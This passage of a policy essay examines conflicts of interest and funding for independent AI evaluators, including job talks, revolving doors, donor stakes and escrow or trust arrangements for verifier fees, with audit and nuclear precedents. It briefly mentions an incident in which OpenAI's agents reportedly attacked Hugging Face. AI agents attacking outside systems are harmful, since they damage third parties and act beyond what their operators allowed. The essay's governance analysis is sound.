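2. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is a listed contributor to the report OpenAI published with its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o.
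3. One of METR's evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing the company.

In the first two cases, an author submitting to *PNAS* would have to disclose the tie if it fell within the 48 months. Under a different rule for auditors, someone who leaves a client to join its audit firm may not take part in an audit that covers any time when they worked for the client. An equivalent rule for AI would bar a former OpenAI researcher from testing models and safeguards that OpenAI built while they were there, but would let them test later ones. This is less arbitrary than a fixed number of months, because it applies to the work that the person might want to defend. It is harder to apply, though, since new models are built with data, code and training methods from old ones.

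Both examples show that an evaluator can answer the checklist truthfully and still leave out something that many readers would want to know, though neither shows that anyone softened a finding. The Forum could easily fix this by asking about employment and consulting during the past three or four years, and nobody would lose their job over the answer.

### The METR evaluator in job talks

The third example is more serious. METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, the month Anthropic planned to go public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself probably explained much of the change.

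Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have told readers about them. That is consistent with its stated policy of mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Its checklist answer of "No" was also correct, because the evaluator did not yet work for Anthropic. The case is therefore good evidence that the checklist question is the wrong one, but not that METR hid anything. A less forthcoming organization could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

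Disclosure may not be enough when a reviewer is discussing a job with the company under review. Professional standards for American auditors require a team member who discusses a job with a client to report the talks and leave the audit, at least until the talks end. A former employee may feel loyal to a company or resent it, but a job candidate needs something from it during the review.

The direction of such a bias is also hard to predict. A company about to sell shares might welcome evidence of rapid progress, while one worried about regulation might prefer a calmer report. Readers can't correct for a possible bias without knowing its direction, which is a reason to prefer recusal to disclosure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that METR had "complete independence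 to form their own conclusions". That statement is about whether Anthropic interfered, but a candidate can want to please the company even if it doesn't interfere.

METR's conclusions came from a team whose members, NDTV reports, disagreed about some questions, so one person probably could not steer the result alone. Recusal halfway through an 11-week project can deprive a small team of knowledge it cannot replace. A workable rule might take the candidate off drafting and judgement calls at once, have a colleague recheck their earlier work, and let them go on answering factual questions.

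### When evaluators move to the developer

The revolving door is the movement of people between companies and the organisations that check them. Koivula and Tlaie list later jobs at evaluated companies among the threats to independence. Even without a job offer, a tester who hopes to apply to a developer in two years already has a reason to be agreeable.

In auditing, the most dangerous job move is from the audit team to a senior post at the client. Section 206 of Sarbanes-Oxley responds by barring the audit firm from auditing that client for a year. If the same rule applied to AI verifiers, a developer could get rid of a troublesome one by hiring its lead evaluator into a senior post. Large companies can usually find another audit firm, but there may be only one or two organisations able to investigate a particular AI risk.

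A cooling-off period for the individual avoids this. An evaluator could agree not to take a job at a developer for, say, 12 months after assessing it. The verifier would have to compensate evaluators in some way, because developers offer higher salaries and the restriction makes evaluation a less attractive career. Some places also limit employers' power to enforce such terms, notably California, where several developers and METR have their offices. A developer could also promise not to recruit people who are evaluating it.

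### Stakes held by rivals and donors

Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 covers control by the developer under review but not by its competitors. If OpenAI controlled an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, AEF-1 would require the evaluator to disclose any equity stake OpenAI held, but section 2.2 would not bar the arrangement. This criticism seems correct, and there is no obvious reason for the omission. An evaluator controlled by a rival has a motive to find faults and could pass the developer's secrets to that rival. The Forum's letter closes most of the gap by saying that frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators.

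Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in the company's Series A, an early funding round, in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. He writes that the public announcements show an investment and an assessment agreement but do not indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1.

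A small stake like this seems to pose little threat to the findings. Anthropic's shares in Goodfire gain value if Goodfire prospers, and losing OpenAI as a customer would not help it prosper. The stake would matter more if it came with a board seat, access to Goodfire's internal information, or the prospect of further investment. Disclosing those terms and guaranteeing that no investor sees client material would probably be enough. If a rival of the client held a controlling stake, disqualifying the verifier would be the only safe answer.

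The SEC's specific bans offer little guidance, because they concern ties to the client and its affiliates. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology set a more useful precedent. They treat a tie to a company as relevant when the company makes a product that competes with one in a treatment guideline. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

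Donors' influence on verifiers is less direct. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 lets these donors hold stakes that nobody has to disclose. A donor with shares in a developer could lose money because of an evaluation they helped to fund, but they might have donated precisely to get critical evaluations. Disclosing large donors' stakes would let readers judge for themselves. A ban on these donations would go further than the evidence supports, since it would cost nonprofit verifiers some of the money that lets them do without developers' fees.

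### Checking one's own work and growing too close

Section 201 of Sarbanes-Oxley exists partly to stop auditors from checking their own work. A firm that designed a company's accounting software has a reason to overlook the software's faults. The same problem arises in AI when a verifier advises a developer and then assesses the result. METR said in its November 2025 progress report that it had continued to help AI companies develop their frontier safety policies, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks. METR would have this conflict if it ever had to judge whether a policy it had advised on was adequate.

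Banning all such help would be a mistake, because an evaluator that finds a hole in a safeguard should be free to tell the developer how to close it. But the people who designed a fix should not certify it, and if the verifier is too small to separate the two jobs, another organisation should do the certifying. Hewitt's case is a mild example of the same issue. He had contributed to OpenAI's own report on GPT-4o, though his work concerned persuasion and the later evaluation concerned mental health.

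Long contact causes a different problem, which auditors call familiarity, as people come to trust one another's explanations. Embedded evaluation deliberately increases that risk because evaluators learn through close contact. Bak-Coleman notes that this approach borrows from nuclear safety, where resident inspectors work at the power plants they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that the plants cannot dismiss, employs these inspectors and limits how long each may stay at one plant to keep them objective.

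The Forum's letter sets no limit on how long an embedded team may stay. This hardly matters yet, since the first teams have only just arrived, but it will if they become permanent. Section 203 is a sensible model for rotation because it replaces the lead partner but keeps the firm, which preserves much of the accumulated knowledge. Five years would be too long in AI, because the current industry is not much older than that. Two years might be reasonable, with a handover of several months. Rotation is not enough on its own, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not make its auditors reliable.

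### Would strict rules leave enough experts?

Defenders of lenient rules usually argue that there are too few experts without ties to developers. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave verifiers who were independent but might miss important faults.

This is a good argument against broad bans, but how many people a ban excludes depends heavily on its wording. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 people can investigate scheming and that 30 of them recently worked for one of three developers, ten at each. Excluding everyone who recently worked for any developer leaves ten people, while excluding only those who recently worked for the developer under review leaves 30 for each evaluation. The narrower rule lets in people from rival companies, who may have grudges or shares from their old jobs, but disclosure or recusal can deal with those conflicts case by case.

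The argument also does not apply to much of what Bak-Coleman asks for. He writes that closing the loopholes in many of his examples would have required disclosures or recusals. Disclosing a former job excludes nobody, and recusal excludes only one person from one project, which can hurt a team of six but does not leave the field without verifiers.

He also complains that AEF-1's authors ignored decades of work on conflicts of interest. By his count, nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, and about a third cite the authors' own work. He objects to its length too, around 19 pages when the medical editors' policy takes about one. That comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access, computing, time and methods. The first complaint is harder to answer, because look-back periods are so common elsewhere that a search of the medical literature would have turned them up quickly.

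In his first article, he makes a more fundamental criticism, which better checklists would not resolve. He argues that many of the Forum's 12 member organisations share staff, board members and funders with one another, with AI companies, and with charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. He mentions Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had similar ties to them.

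A map of connections cannot show that those connections changed any report, but Bak-Coleman's standard is whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free from undue influence. METR has adopted nearly the same standard. Under its policy, staff are to write down the full details of a conflict and consider whether someone unaffiliated with METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The SEC uses a similar test, but it can overrule an auditor who gets it wrong, whereas METR applies the test to itself. NPR found that external evaluators have no uniform rules.

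The overlap among evaluators also weakens the Forum's safeguard of embedding several organisations that can disagree in public. In another of Bak-Coleman's examples, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, and OpenAI has engaged both organisations. Verifiers that share advisers and donors can still disagree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected verifiers. A developer could partly correct for this by including a university group or government institute from outside that circle.

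### A worked example

Suppose a developer asks a nonprofit verifier with a team of six to assess a new model and the system that monitors it. The verifier has five ties. The table compares AEF-1 with American audit rules, which do not govern AI verifiers and are included only as an analogy.

| Tie | Under AEF-1 | Under audit rules |
|---|---|---|
| A rival developer owns 8% of the verifier's commercial subsidiary and has no board seat | Disclose the stake | No specific ban; the reasonable-investor test applies |
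| The verifier sells the developer a monitoring tool for $300,000 a year, out of a total income of $5 million, and the tool is part of the system under review | Probably no control, so disclose | Disqualifies the whole organisation |
| One tester left the developer seven months ago | The employment question does not cover it; the general duty to disclose probably does | The tester stays off anything that covers their time there |
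| Another tester is discussing a job with the developer | As above | The tester reports the talks and leaves the team, at least until they end |
| The team leader's sister owns $10,000 of the developer's shares | No specific question covers it; the general duty might | No specific ban, because the stake is far below 5% |

Under AEF-1, the verifier can go ahead with all six people. A candid verifier would disclose at least four of the ties in its report, but a reluctant one might mention only the rival's stake and the tool. The audit rules would bar the verifier from doing the work at all. Cancelling the contract would not fully solve the problem, because the verifier would still be judging a tool it had built.

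A sensible rule for AI would fall between these results. The verifier would end the contract or decline the job, and even if it ended the contract, it would leave the monitoring system to another organisation. The job candidate would leave the team, and the former employee would work only on parts of the model they had not helped build. The other four people could work on any part of the model, but the report should disclose that one of them has a sister who owns shares.

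## How does paying in advance into an irrevocable arrangement work?

The developer pays for an assessment before the work begins. A neutral party holds the money and pays the verifier under rules that both sides fixed beforehand, so the developer cannot punish an unwelcome finding by withholding the fee. The developer can still decline to hire the verifier again or withdraw anything it provides separately, such as free use of its models.

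A neutral party can hold the money in escrow, under a contract that sets the conditions for releasing it, or as trustee of an irrevocable trust, which the payer cannot cancel. No AI developer is publicly known to pay a verifier through either arrangement. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) listed funding among the unanswered questions about embedded evaluators and quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that "the problem, as always, is money".

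### From the budget to the last payment

The process below is a proposal based on ordinary escrow practice, and the figures are invented. Suppose a developer wants a one-year assessment that will cost $6 million.

The two sides first agree on what the verifier will examine and what that will cost. The budget should cover staff, computing and security, with a reserve for unexpected costs. It might also cover legal costs, since the AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and a small nonprofit could struggle to pay for a long defence. Someone other than the developer should check the total, because a developer can limit scrutiny by agreeing to too small a budget.

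The developer then deposits the whole $6 million before the verifier starts. The timing matters because a verifier has less bargaining power once it has hired people and turned down other clients. If the developer deposits in instalments, it can stop at any due date. A developer that doesn't want to tie up cash could instead provide an irrevocable letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay when someone presents specified documents. The bank has to pay even if the developer changes its mind.

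The holder would usually be a bank, a law firm or a trust company. An escrow holder normally follows written instructions and makes no judgements of its own. If the parties disagree, it will often stop paying until they settle, or ask a court to decide who gets the money. A developer could exploit this by objecting to every payment, so the agreement should require the holder to keep paying unless an arbitrator orders it to stop.

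The agreement also sets when the holder releases the money. In this example, the holder might pay $1.5 million at the start, $300,000 a month for 12 months, and $900,000 when the verifier delivers its report. Dates are the safest triggers because nobody can dispute them. Payment for completed work gives the verifier more reason to finish, but someone has to confirm that the work is complete. No payment should depend on what the report concludes.

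If the work costs more than expected, the developer has to top up the fund. It should commit to this in advance, for example by agreeing to restore the balance whenever it falls below three months of planned spending, up to a fixed ceiling. An independent cost reviewer could approve anything above the ceiling. If the developer only promised to discuss extra money, the verifier would again depend on its goodwill, which is the problem escrow was supposed to solve.

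The parties can name an arbitrator for disputes at the outset and set a short deadline for decisions. The arbitrator should rule only on whether the verifier did the work it promised. A developer that thinks the report is wrong can publish a reply, but it should not be able to contest the conclusions in a payment dispute.

Finally, the agreement has to specify who gets any money left over. If it returns to the developer, the developer gains by obstructing the work or ending it early. If the verifier keeps it, the verifier gains by skipping tests, much as auditors on low fees in Gujarat probably did. It is probably best spent on the next assessment of the same developer, whoever carries it out.

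### Who can take the money back?

A prepaid fee is simpler than escrow or a trust because the developer pays the verifier directly. It also removes the threat of non-payment, but it protects the money less well. The table shows the usual legal position in countries such as the United States and England, though the wording of the agreement can change the result.

| | Prepaid fee | Escrow | Irrevocable trust |
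|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the money? | The verifier | A neutral holder | A trustee |
| Can the developer recover it? | Yes, if the contract provides for refunds or the verifier does not do the work | Yes, if a release condition allows it or the verifier agrees | Only if the trust's terms give it something back |
| What if the developer becomes insolvent? | The verifier usually keeps what it has earned, but creditors may claim the rest | Creditors can usually take only what the developer could have recovered | Creditors usually cannot reach it, apart from any interest the developer kept |
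| What if the verifier becomes insolvent? | Its creditors can claim the money | Money it has not yet earned usually stays with the holder | Unspent money stays in the trust and can pay a successor |

An escrow agreement is a contract, so the developer and the verifier can usually cancel it together. A developer could therefore press the verifier to give up the balance in exchange for a better contract next year. A trust can prevent this if its terms commit the money to the assessment, because the trustee then has a duty to that purpose and not only to the two parties. An escrow agreement can offer similar protection by requiring a third party's consent to any change.

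An irrevocable trust does not always protect the money from the payer's creditors. American companies often set aside executives' deferred pay in a "rabbi trust". The company cannot take the money back, but its creditors can claim it if the company becomes insolvent. A trust for a verifier should therefore state that the developer's creditors have no claim. Even then, a court may reverse the transfer if the developer was already insolvent when it paid or was trying to cheat its creditors, though a fair price for real work is easier to defend than a gift.

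For the largest developers, insolvency is probably less of a worry than a change of mind. Insolvency matters more for smaller developers, because a company running out of money also has strong reasons to release a model before anyone has finished checking it.

### Nuclear plants and oil spills

The most established precedent comes from nuclear power. Dismantling a plant and cleaning up its site costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the bills arrive after the plant has stopped earning money. Since 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required owners to show that they will be able to pay. An owner may deposit the full amount before the plant starts running, but most American owners have built up a fund gradually over the plant's working life. Either way, the money goes into a separate account, usually a trust, that the owner does not administer.

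The rules cover several steps that a verifier's fund would need. Owners of running plants must report on their funds at least every two years and make up any shortfall. They may not manage the fund's investments from day to day. Once a plant has closed, its owner can spend the money only in stages. It may spend 3% of a standard sum on planning, another 20% after submitting a plan for the work, and more only after filing a cost estimate for that particular site.

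These funds have still run short. After the 2008 financial crisis, the NRC asked the owners of more than a dozen plants to explain apparent shortfalls. In Britain, taxpayers had to add more than £10 billion in the early 2020s to the fund for eight nuclear plants. Regulators can also allow new uses for a fund. In 2015 the NRC let the owner of the Vermont Yankee plant use part of its trust to manage spent fuel, despite objections from the state of Vermont.

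Nuclear decommissioning trusts show that companies can lock money away for decades and release it in stages under outside supervision. They provide little evidence on whether this makes anyone more candid, because the contractors who dismantle a reactor do not judge its owner. A public regulator also oversees the trusts, whereas a private agreement between a developer and a verifier would have no such oversight.

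BP's response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill comes closer in one respect. BP put $20 billion for claims into an irrevocable trust, in instalments, and pledged other assets as security until it had paid in full. It separately committed $500 million over ten years to independent research on the spill, so scientists received BP's money to study damage that BP had caused. BP appointed half of the board that awarded the grants, but researchers did not need BP's approval to publish. A developer could copy the security for unpaid instalments and the freedom to publish, but should not appoint half the board.

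### Does any AI rule require it?

No AI standard, law or contract in force is publicly known to require escrow or irrevocable funding for verifiers. An unpublished contract could require either, since developers rarely publish their agreements with evaluators.

The fourth condition in the Forum's letter comes closest to a requirement, though it has no legal force. It calls for "funding mechanisms that give them confidence they will remain funded even in these cases", meaning when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions or choose reasonable methods that the company dislikes. The condition specifies a result, and escrow is only one way to achieve it. A verifier with enough money from donors could meet the condition without advance payment from the developer. The condition also depends on the evaluator's own confidence, which an outsider can't easily check, whereas anyone who reads an escrow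 agreement can see whether the money is secure.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed evaluators but said pooled or government funding would be better. Escrow is most attractive as an interim measure, because a single developer could set up an account within weeks, while a pool like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose would take years of negotiation between competitors.

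### How much influence does escrow remove?

A simple formula helps to show what escrow changes. The verifier's financial stake in pleasing the developer is:

r×R + b×B + d×V

R is the fees the developer has not yet paid, B is the verifier's other business with the developer, and V is the value of renewing the contract. After an adverse finding, the verifier loses R with probability r and B with probability b, and the chance of renewal falls by d.

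Suppose, with invented figures, that R is $6 million, B is $2 million, V is $8 million, and r, b and d are all 0.5. The table shows the stake in millions of dollars under several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Unpaid fees (r×R) | Other business (b×B) | Renewal (d×V) | Total stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Full escrow | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Full escrow and no other business | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
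| The same, with half the value of renewal also secured in advance | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Full escrow removes $3 million of the $8 million stake, and a ban on other business removes another $1 million. The other $4 million remains because it depends on renewal. The developer could reduce it by committing to more than one year of work from the start, as in the last row.

Whether reducing the verifier's stake changes its behaviour depends on how much it would lose by wrongly clearing a dangerous model. Suppose it would lose an expected $4.5 million in reputation and future clients. If it considered only money, it would do better to please the developer when its stake was $8 million or $5 million, but not when it was $4 million. In this case, escrow works only in combination with the ban on other business.

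The benefit of escrow also depends on when the developer would otherwise have paid. A verifier that bills monthly has already received most of its fee by the time it writes its report, so R is small when the temptation is greatest. A verifier paid entirely on delivery still has its whole fee at risk at that point, so escrow helps it much more.

The formula is only a rough guide. It counts fees but not the cost of doing the work, which a verifier no longer bears if it loses the contract, so its real loss is usually smaller than the lost income. Nobody knows the chances used in the formula, and a verifier may overestimate them out of caution. The formula also leaves out friendship, unconscious bias and the hope of a job.

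Putting the evaluation fee in escrow would change little for some of today's verifiers. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so it has no fees to protect. Accenture does charge fees, but its joint business with Anthropic may well be worth more to it than the fees. Escrow would most help a small specialist that charges for its evaluations and has few other clients.

### Money outside the arrangement

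Outside funding is anything of value that the developer gives the verifier outside the protected arrangement, such as consulting contracts, grants, investments or free computing. If the developer can still withdraw this funding, it can punish the verifier despite the escrow. In the example above, adding a $6 million consulting contract raises B from $2 million to $8 million, so the stake returns to its original $8 million even with full escrow.

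Computing credits, which let a verifier run a developer's models without paying, are probably the most important kind of outside funding in AI evaluation. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company under investigation therefore supplied one of the main resources for the investigation. METR also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

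This does not show that OpenAI influenced the findings, and a company whose agents have caused an incident arguably should pay for the investigation. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage directs, also treats credits differently from cash. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

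There are reasons to treat free credits more leniently than cash. A verifier can't pay salaries with them, and they cost the developer less than their list price. Without credits, only well-funded organisations could afford extensive tests. But a developer can cut off credits immediately, and a verifier that needs to test a particular model may have nowhere else to run it. Free credits seem acceptable if the developer commits a fixed amount in advance and gives up the right to cancel it.

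Another option is to put cash in escrow and have the verifier buy its computing at a fixed price. The verifier would then need tighter controls on its spending. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes how thieves used METR's access to a developer's models for three weeks. METR had no way to cap spending on the credits, and its own heavy use made the theft hard to notice. METR lost no cash because the developer had supplied the credits free. If it had bought them from a $6 million fund, it would have lost a tenth of the fund.

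Neither method protects the verifier's access, because the developer could make every payment and still limit how many queries the verifier may send. The contract should treat such limits as a breach.

Donations from a developer's staff are harder to classify. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, employees of Anthropic gave 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI gave 6%, all in unrestricted personal donations. Transluce received nothing directly from the companies that year. Neither company can order its employees to stop giving, so these donations are not outside funding in the strict sense. But the donors might stop if they thought Transluce had treated their employer unfairly, and an escrow agreement with the employer would not prevent that. Transluce publishes the percentages every year, which at least lets readers judge the risk.

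A complete ban on outside funding would be simple to enforce but would hurt small verifiers, which rely on free computing for general research as well as for evaluations. A more practical rule would ban consulting work and new investments during the assessment and for a year afterwards. It would allow computing credits and existing grants if the developer could not withdraw them, and would require the verifier to publish the value of everything it received.

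### Renewal

The largest gap in escrow's protection is that it cannot stop the prospect of renewal from influencing a current evaluation. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent the prospect of future access from having the same effect.

The prospect of renewal can influence a verifier even when no money is involved. Reuters reports that SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, and that Anthropic would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the present review. Anthropic may want to see whether the partnership works before it shares more. But SecureBio now has something to gain from Anthropic's goodwill, and putting money in escrow would not remove that incentive.

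A longer commitment reduces the problem without solving it. If the developer pays for three years in advance, the verifier can publish two annual reports before it needs to think much about renewal, but by the third year the incentive to secure renewal has returned. A long commitment also makes it harder to replace a poor verifier and gives the two organisations more time to grow close. The alternative is to let someone other than the developer decide on renewal, or at least to make the developer publish its reasons for ending the relationship. Notice periods can also give the verifier time to find other work.

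### Underestimated budgets

Escrow protects only the amount the parties put in, and nobody has much experience of what a deep AI investigation costs. The $400,000 of credits that METR used in the Hugging Face case reportedly lasted six days. At that rate, two months of work would cost about $4 million, but an estimate attributed to METR in October 2026 put the cost at more than $10 million. The reason for the difference is not clear from the figures alone, but a developer that had budgeted from the shorter investigation would have left the verifier with far too little money.

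A cost overrun restores the developer's influence at the worst time, because a verifier is most likely to need more money when it has found something that deserves a closer look. If the $6 million assessment ends up needing $9 million and the developer can refuse the other $3 million, the verifier's stake rises by $1.5 million, with r still at 0.5.

Binding top-ups are therefore as important as the first deposit. A developer could reasonably object that an open-ended commitment would let the verifier spend without limit. A ceiling of perhaps twice the original budget, with an independent reviewer to approve unusual costs, would protect both sides.

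### Captured holders and hidden vetoes

Even if an arrangement is formally irrevocable, the developer can still control the holder of the money. A bank that hopes to manage the developer's share sale has a reason to interpret unclear terms in the developer's favour, and a trustee that the developer can replace has an even stronger one. The developer should therefore not choose or dismiss the holder alone. The holder should also have as little discretion as possible, because it's hard to find a large bank with no interest in a large AI company's business, and a holder that only follows a timetable has few chances to favour the developer.

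Release conditions are a subtler danger, because a condition that looks like routine administration can work as a veto. Some examples are:

- **The developer must accept the report.** It can withhold acceptance until the verifier softens a finding. The holder should pay when the verifier delivers the report.
- **The verifier must complete all planned tests.** The developer can prevent this by delaying access. A test should count as complete if the developer caused the delay.
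- **The report must be published.** A developer that can delay publication can also delay payment. The holder should pay on delivery even if the two sides are still arguing about redactions.
- **The work must be satisfactory.** This leaves the standard open, and the developer will often be the one to apply it. The agreement should list the work in terms that an arbitrator can check.

Confidentiality clauses can have the same effect. If any breach lets the developer reclaim the money, it can search an unwelcome report for a sentence that reveals too much. The developer should be able to claim compensation for a real leak separately, while the holder keeps paying.

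### Paying a verifier that does poor work

If the holder pays on fixed dates whatever happens, a careless verifier can save money by running fewer tests and copying the developer's account of its own safeguards. The developer might not complain, because a report produced with so little checking is usually favourable.

Holding back part of the fee until the verifier delivers specified work helps a little, but a verifier can produce a document of the right length without much thought. The Gujarat reform combined secure pay with repeat measurements by other people. For AI, a second organisation could examine the verifier's records, rerun a random sample of its tests and report how well the results held up. The original budget should cover this, because a developer has little reason to pay later for a check on a report it likes.

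Someone also needs the power to dismiss a verifier that performs badly, or the fund may keep paying for worthless work. If the developer has this power, it can use poor quality as an excuse to remove a critic. An independent panel could decide instead, on published grounds that exclude disagreement with the findings. The remaining money should then pay a replacement that the panel chooses, so that the developer saves nothing by getting rid of the first verifier.

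## What other ways are there to pay verifiers?

AI verifiers rely on some mix of developers' fees, donations, government money, investors' capital and free computing power. Reformers have also proposed a pooled industry fund, a compulsory levy and payment by insurers, but nobody has publicly set up any of these to pay for checks on frontier developers. Each route gives someone other than the developer at least some control over the money, but fewer stop the developer from choosing its verifier.

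### Fees from the developer

Accenture's work for Anthropic is the largest known example of a developer paying its own verifier. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That figure is not Accenture's fee, so outsiders can't tell how much Accenture would lose if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

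Accenture will recover its own $1 billion only if developers keep buying embedded evaluations, which gives it a further incentive to be an evaluator they want to hire. The deal is not exclusive, as The Tribune reports in *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, and Accenture may work for other developers. More clients would make it less dependent on Anthropic, but a reputation for leniency might help it win them.

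Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude, Anthropic's family of models. When Anthropic (2025) announced the companies' joint business group, it planned to have about 30,000 Accenture staff trained on Claude. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's consulting sales, even if Anthropic never retaliated.

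Anthropic treats direct payment as a temporary solution. CNBC (2026) quotes the company as saying that it would pay Accenture itself because of "the importance and urgency of this work", but also that "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources." The Tribune traces this position to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. This is a notable concession from the company that is paying, although five years is long for a temporary arrangement.

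### Verifiers that refuse developers' cash

METR and AVERI have shown that a verifier can do substantial work without a fee. METR supplied two employees and a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation and took no payment from OpenAI. In September, Anthropic was discussing embedded evaluation pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which planned to use their own money.

AVERI took no payment for its 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. According to MINT Research, AVERI used encrypted hardware to keep its questions hidden from Google and the model's internals hidden from AVERI. The test ran on Google's cloud. Google received a confidential report, while the public got a description of the method but no safety score. This arrangement was reasonable for a trial of a new method, but it shows that an unpaid verifier can still produce findings that only the developer sees.

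Both organisations still rely on developers for free computing. AVERI's general research is fairly safe because it has six suppliers of credits and could continue without any one of them. But AVERI still depends on a single supplier when it wants to test a model that only that supplier offers.

Donors, rather than developers, can pay for verifiers' computing. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, gave a $600,000 grant for computing to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. METR used credits worth about two-thirds of that amount in six days on the Hugging Face case, so a fund that replaced developers' credits throughout the field would have to be much larger.

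Private investors can also fund verifiers. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Investors' money lets a verifier operate for a while without payment from developers. Eventually the investors will want revenue, and the verifier's independence will depend on whether that revenue comes from developers or from the businesses that buy developers' models.

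### What philanthropy pays for

METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organisation TED. According to RAND (2024), the project committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND for joint work on testing frontier models. METR also has grants from foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

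METR's income has risen quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. One news site annualised this to $142 million, but that assumes donors will keep committing at the same rate, and a commitment can cover several years of spending.

The argument for philanthropy is that developers cannot stop a foundation's grant to METR if they dislike its findings. Donations also let a verifier choose its own questions, including ones that no developer would pay it to investigate. METR calls independent funding "crucial" to pursuing the research it considers most promising.

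METR has also tightened its rules on who may donate. In an undated forum post, its founder Beth Barnes said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers, though Transluce still accepts them.

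Koivula and Tlaie wrote in 2025 that philanthropic support was unpredictable and too small to sustain the field. Donations to METR have risen fivefold, which weakens the complaint about size in METR's case, at least for now, but its funding is still unpredictable because donations can also fall. Barnes's post said fundraising limited recruitment because AI companies' pay had risen so fast. But Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers after its recent fundraising.

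### The dispute over donors

A verifier funded by philanthropy depends on its donors, and some donors to AI safety have invested in AI companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives give it money. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but it does not rule out money from investors.

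The most widely read version of the objection came from Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, in September 2026. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises his post, which had nearly 5 million views, but notes that Protos did not verify it. Bass claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. He called for Congress to investigate.

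Some of the background is better established than the claim. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, and later estimated the donated holding at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is also married to Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive.

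Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. The alleged chain also has a gap, since METR's public list of donors names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures. But the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose own donors METR does not name, so it can't settle the question.

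Moskovitz's reply deals with personal profit, but a weaker conflict remains. If a foundation held $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, a 5% fall in their price would reduce what it could give away by about $386 million, more than five times METR's new commitments. Its staff might want to avoid such a loss for charitable reasons. The size of the stake does not show that anyone has acted on this motive.

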